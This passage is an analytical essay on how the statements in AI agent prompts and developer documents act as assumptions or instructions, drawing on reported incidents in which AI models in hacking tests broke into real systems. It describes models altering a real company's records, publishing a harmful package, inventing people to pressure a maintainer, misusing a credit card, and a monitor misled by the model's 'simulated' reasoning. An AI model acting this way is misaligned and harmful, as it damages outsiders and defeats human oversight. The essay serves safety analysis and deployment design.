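A model's developer can't know about the courier, so it publishes more general documents. Statements of intended use describe the tasks the developer has in mind, and narrow the promise somewhat, as an operational design domain does. A usage policy forbids certain uses. It is optative and concerns the world, but the developer can't make every user comply, so relying on the policy means relying on an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense. Behaviour documents are also optative, but they describe how the developer wants the model to act. System cards, which report test results when a model is released, are mostly indicative statements about the model.

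The difference matters when a deployer wants to rely on one of these statements. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recalled that one of them had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business test after calling the practice unethical. This is a finding about a model under test, and a shop that lets an agent set prices should want to know it. Anthropic also described the classifiers on its released models, which are programs that block prohibited hacking requests. That statement is about the machine, and outsiders can test it.

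The same post described some serious misbehaviour in hacking tests as unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. This claim depends on what people ask agents to do as well as on the model. Anthropic's own results give some reason to doubt it. In its simulations of ordinary programming jobs that an agent could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary, Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. Real employers also set impossible tasks by accident, though nobody has published how often.

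### Hacking tests that reached real organisations

A false domain assumption exposed the misbehaviour. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The security company Irregular built the test environments involved. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines with internet access.

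Anthropic first reported three incidents, after searching 141,006 test runs. In September it added a fourth, which dated from January and which the first search had missed. Altogether, four models had broken into outside systems in seven runs. More than one assumption had failed:

| Evaluators' assumption | What the agents had to go on | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is sealed | The prompt denied any internet access | The internet was open |
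| Everything within reach belongs to the exercise | The prompt set no limits on where to search | Real organisations were within reach |
| The fictional company exists only in the test | A company name | A real company had nearly the same name |
| The target stays available | An order to find the flag | One target shut down after 24 hours, and an agent disabled another by accident |
| An agent with an impossible task can give up | In one run, a command for ending the task | The command didn't work |

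Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the real company for the fictional one in four runs, and copied and altered its users' records. Mythos 5 put a harmful package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The other two models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model, broke into systems unrelated to the test.

The open connection made one line of the prompt false. It also added the whole internet to the shared phenomena without the designers' knowledge, and the designers had given no instructions about systems they thought the agents couldn't touch.

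Other developers used the same test company. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular described cases involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as instances of the same fault in the test environment, and declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that Meta also attributed its model's unintended internet access to a misconfiguration.

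By contrast, in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. "The test environment is sealed" can't be a domain assumption if the machine can unseal it, so for such agents it has to be a requirement that somebody enforces.

### A false statement or a bad model?

In July Anthropic put most of the blame on the environment. The prompt said there was no internet access, so the agents took the real systems they found for part of the simulation. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. Outside critics blamed management. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, quote Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who pointed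 out that security firms routinely use isolated environments and have to make sure they work.

By September the company still thought that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, but it had stopped taking the agents' written reasoning as proof of what they believed. Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, changing the text to see what difference it made.

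For Mythos 5, the researchers showed a fresh copy of the model each tool result separately, and it judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. The researchers then added stronger signs of reality just before the model committed to publishing the package. This raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

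Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The researchers tried three additions:

| Added to the transcript | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still used the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
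| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the missing premise was about permission. The July explanation fits this model fairly well if "the target is simulated" is replaced with "the owner has agreed".

A misconfigured environment is a weak explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour, and another incident makes it weaker still. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave the model internet access on purpose, so misconfiguration can't explain what happened. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes how the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer. AISI found that it carried on even after repeatedly receiving information that its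 targets were real people with no connection to the test. When Anthropic reran the test from one point in that transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

One clear sentence stopped Mythos 5 in one set of reruns, but repeated information did not stop it in the other. The results may not conflict, since the scenarios differ, but a true statement of fact is not a reliable way to restrain this model.

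The agent's false assumption that everything was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads transcripts after the event for signs of sabotage or recklessness. In a later trial, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, which kept describing everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

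### Instructions instead of claims

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets new rules for organisations that test its models without the usual safeguards. One rule is that prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The rule, which followed an accident, is a rediscovery of Jackson's distinction between moods. If somebody leaves a connection open, the claim becomes false, but an agent given the instruction still knows what its operators want when it finds the connection.

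Other rules deal with D directly. Testers have to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and state which systems and actions are in scope. A real-time monitor that has been given the scope has to end any run that goes outside it.

In another set of reruns, the researchers tested how much an instruction helps by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had received, 55% when it had taken one more turn since, and 40% when it had taken three more turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. An instruction at the top of a prompt may be thousands of turns old by the time it matters. But these reruns started in the middle of an attack, and an instruction given at the outset might have kept the model from starting one.

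Permission to give up worked well in a different model, an unreleased research model that had lost its target when the machine shut down. The researchers added a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. Near the point where the target disappeared, the model used the command within four turns every time. Later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. In the shop, the equivalent is a line telling the agent to hand a case to staff if the records don't make sense. That line has to come before the agent commits to an answer.

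### Does behaviour in tests represent behaviour in use?

The evidence for premise A, that the model follows its instructions, comes from tests. These tests are evidence about use only if the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. This is the old assumption that two distributions match, with the added difficulty that the model may be able to distinguish testing from use.

Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the incidents. None had combined mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real with a task that could not be solved within its scope. The company has since built a simulated exercise of this kind and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

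The environment was a simulation, and in every one of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning correctly treated something about the situation as fake. In 76% of these runs it described the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but took the people or organisations for bots or actors. The two newer models also did severe harm only after correctly describing the environment as simulated.

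That makes the percentages hard to use. The models seem to have behaved worse when they recognised the test, so the results may look too bad. The automated tester also tried to provoke harmful actions, which probably raised the figures further. People usually worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test, and Anthropic lists this among the ways testing could fail as models improve. The ranking is better evidence than the rates, since Mythos 5 did far worse than the two newer models under the same conditions, though the difference between 31% and 33% is not meaningful.

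In the original incidents, models mistook real environments for tests. If they never made that mistake, correctly recognising a test would be harmless. Anthropic suggests that training may be partly responsible for the mistake, because many of its training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation, and it was right each time. In one episode, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that the environment was a sandbox anyway.

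Some invented numbers show how strong this lean could be without any dishonesty. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the situations in a model's training is real, and the model then sees a sign that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the situation is real rise from 1:999 to 100:999, which is only a 9% chance. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 91%. A fair reasoner should therefore have changed its mind fairly soon, but Mythos 5 moved the other way. When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers near the start and in almost none by the time it published the package.

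The independence is doubtful, though, because anyone who can build a convincing copy of one website can build more, and realistic details are normal in these exercises, as Anthropic pointed out in July. If a simulation were perfect, an agent could not tell it from the real world by inspecting it, so the only protection would be an agent that behaves the same way in both.

### Can a capable agent find the false assumptions itself?

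It therefore seems that somebody has to write out D, S and R again for each deployment. The evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues propose likewise ties each claim to a stated deployment domain. The reruns are good evidence for this view. The same model, with the same training, used a stranger's system in most runs but never did so after one note was added, and no system card could have supplied that note. The work is manageable for the refund agent, whose prompt has five lines and whose tools reach only two systems.

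The opposing view is that capable agents need fewer written assumptions because they can check the world for themselves. A lift controller can't check whether the brake has worn, but an agent might notice that customers keep complaining about delivery dates. The unreleased research model wrote at length about whether the internet it had reached was real, and ran experiments to find out, but got the answer wrong. It did so again in 75% of reruns. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack without prompting. In July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about more advanced models. But when its researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

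The newer models provide better evidence. Given the transcript in which Mythos 5 was about to commit itself to the harmful package, Mythos 5.1 declined to take the next step about 85% of the time and Opus 5 declined every time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 did badly in another case, however, almost always carrying on from the point where the research model had started on its neighbours' systems.

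The improvement seems to come more from training than from capability. Mythos 5 could identify most of the signs that a situation was real when it saw them one at a time, yet it did harm in 82% of runs of the simulated exercise, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic had left some environments that teach a model to accept failure out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make it lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released version.

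An agent also can't replace the optative half of a prompt by checking the world. It can find out whether a company is real, but not whether the owner has agreed to an attack, unless somebody has recorded it. The shop's agent could work out from customers' messages that the courier's dates are three days early, but the shop has to decide whether it wants to refund people who are a day late.

A prompt can make use of both views by stating an assumption together with what to do if it fails: "Customers should have logged in. If you see signs that this one hasn't, don't refund anything and call a member of staff." The agent then has a reason to look for signs that the assumption is false, and an instruction that still applies if it finds them. The instruction should send the case to a person, because an agent that is willing to doubt its prompt can also reject a true assumption, either through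 its own reasoning or because a customer persuades it to. For example, a thief with a stolen order number could claim that the delivery date in the record is wrong.
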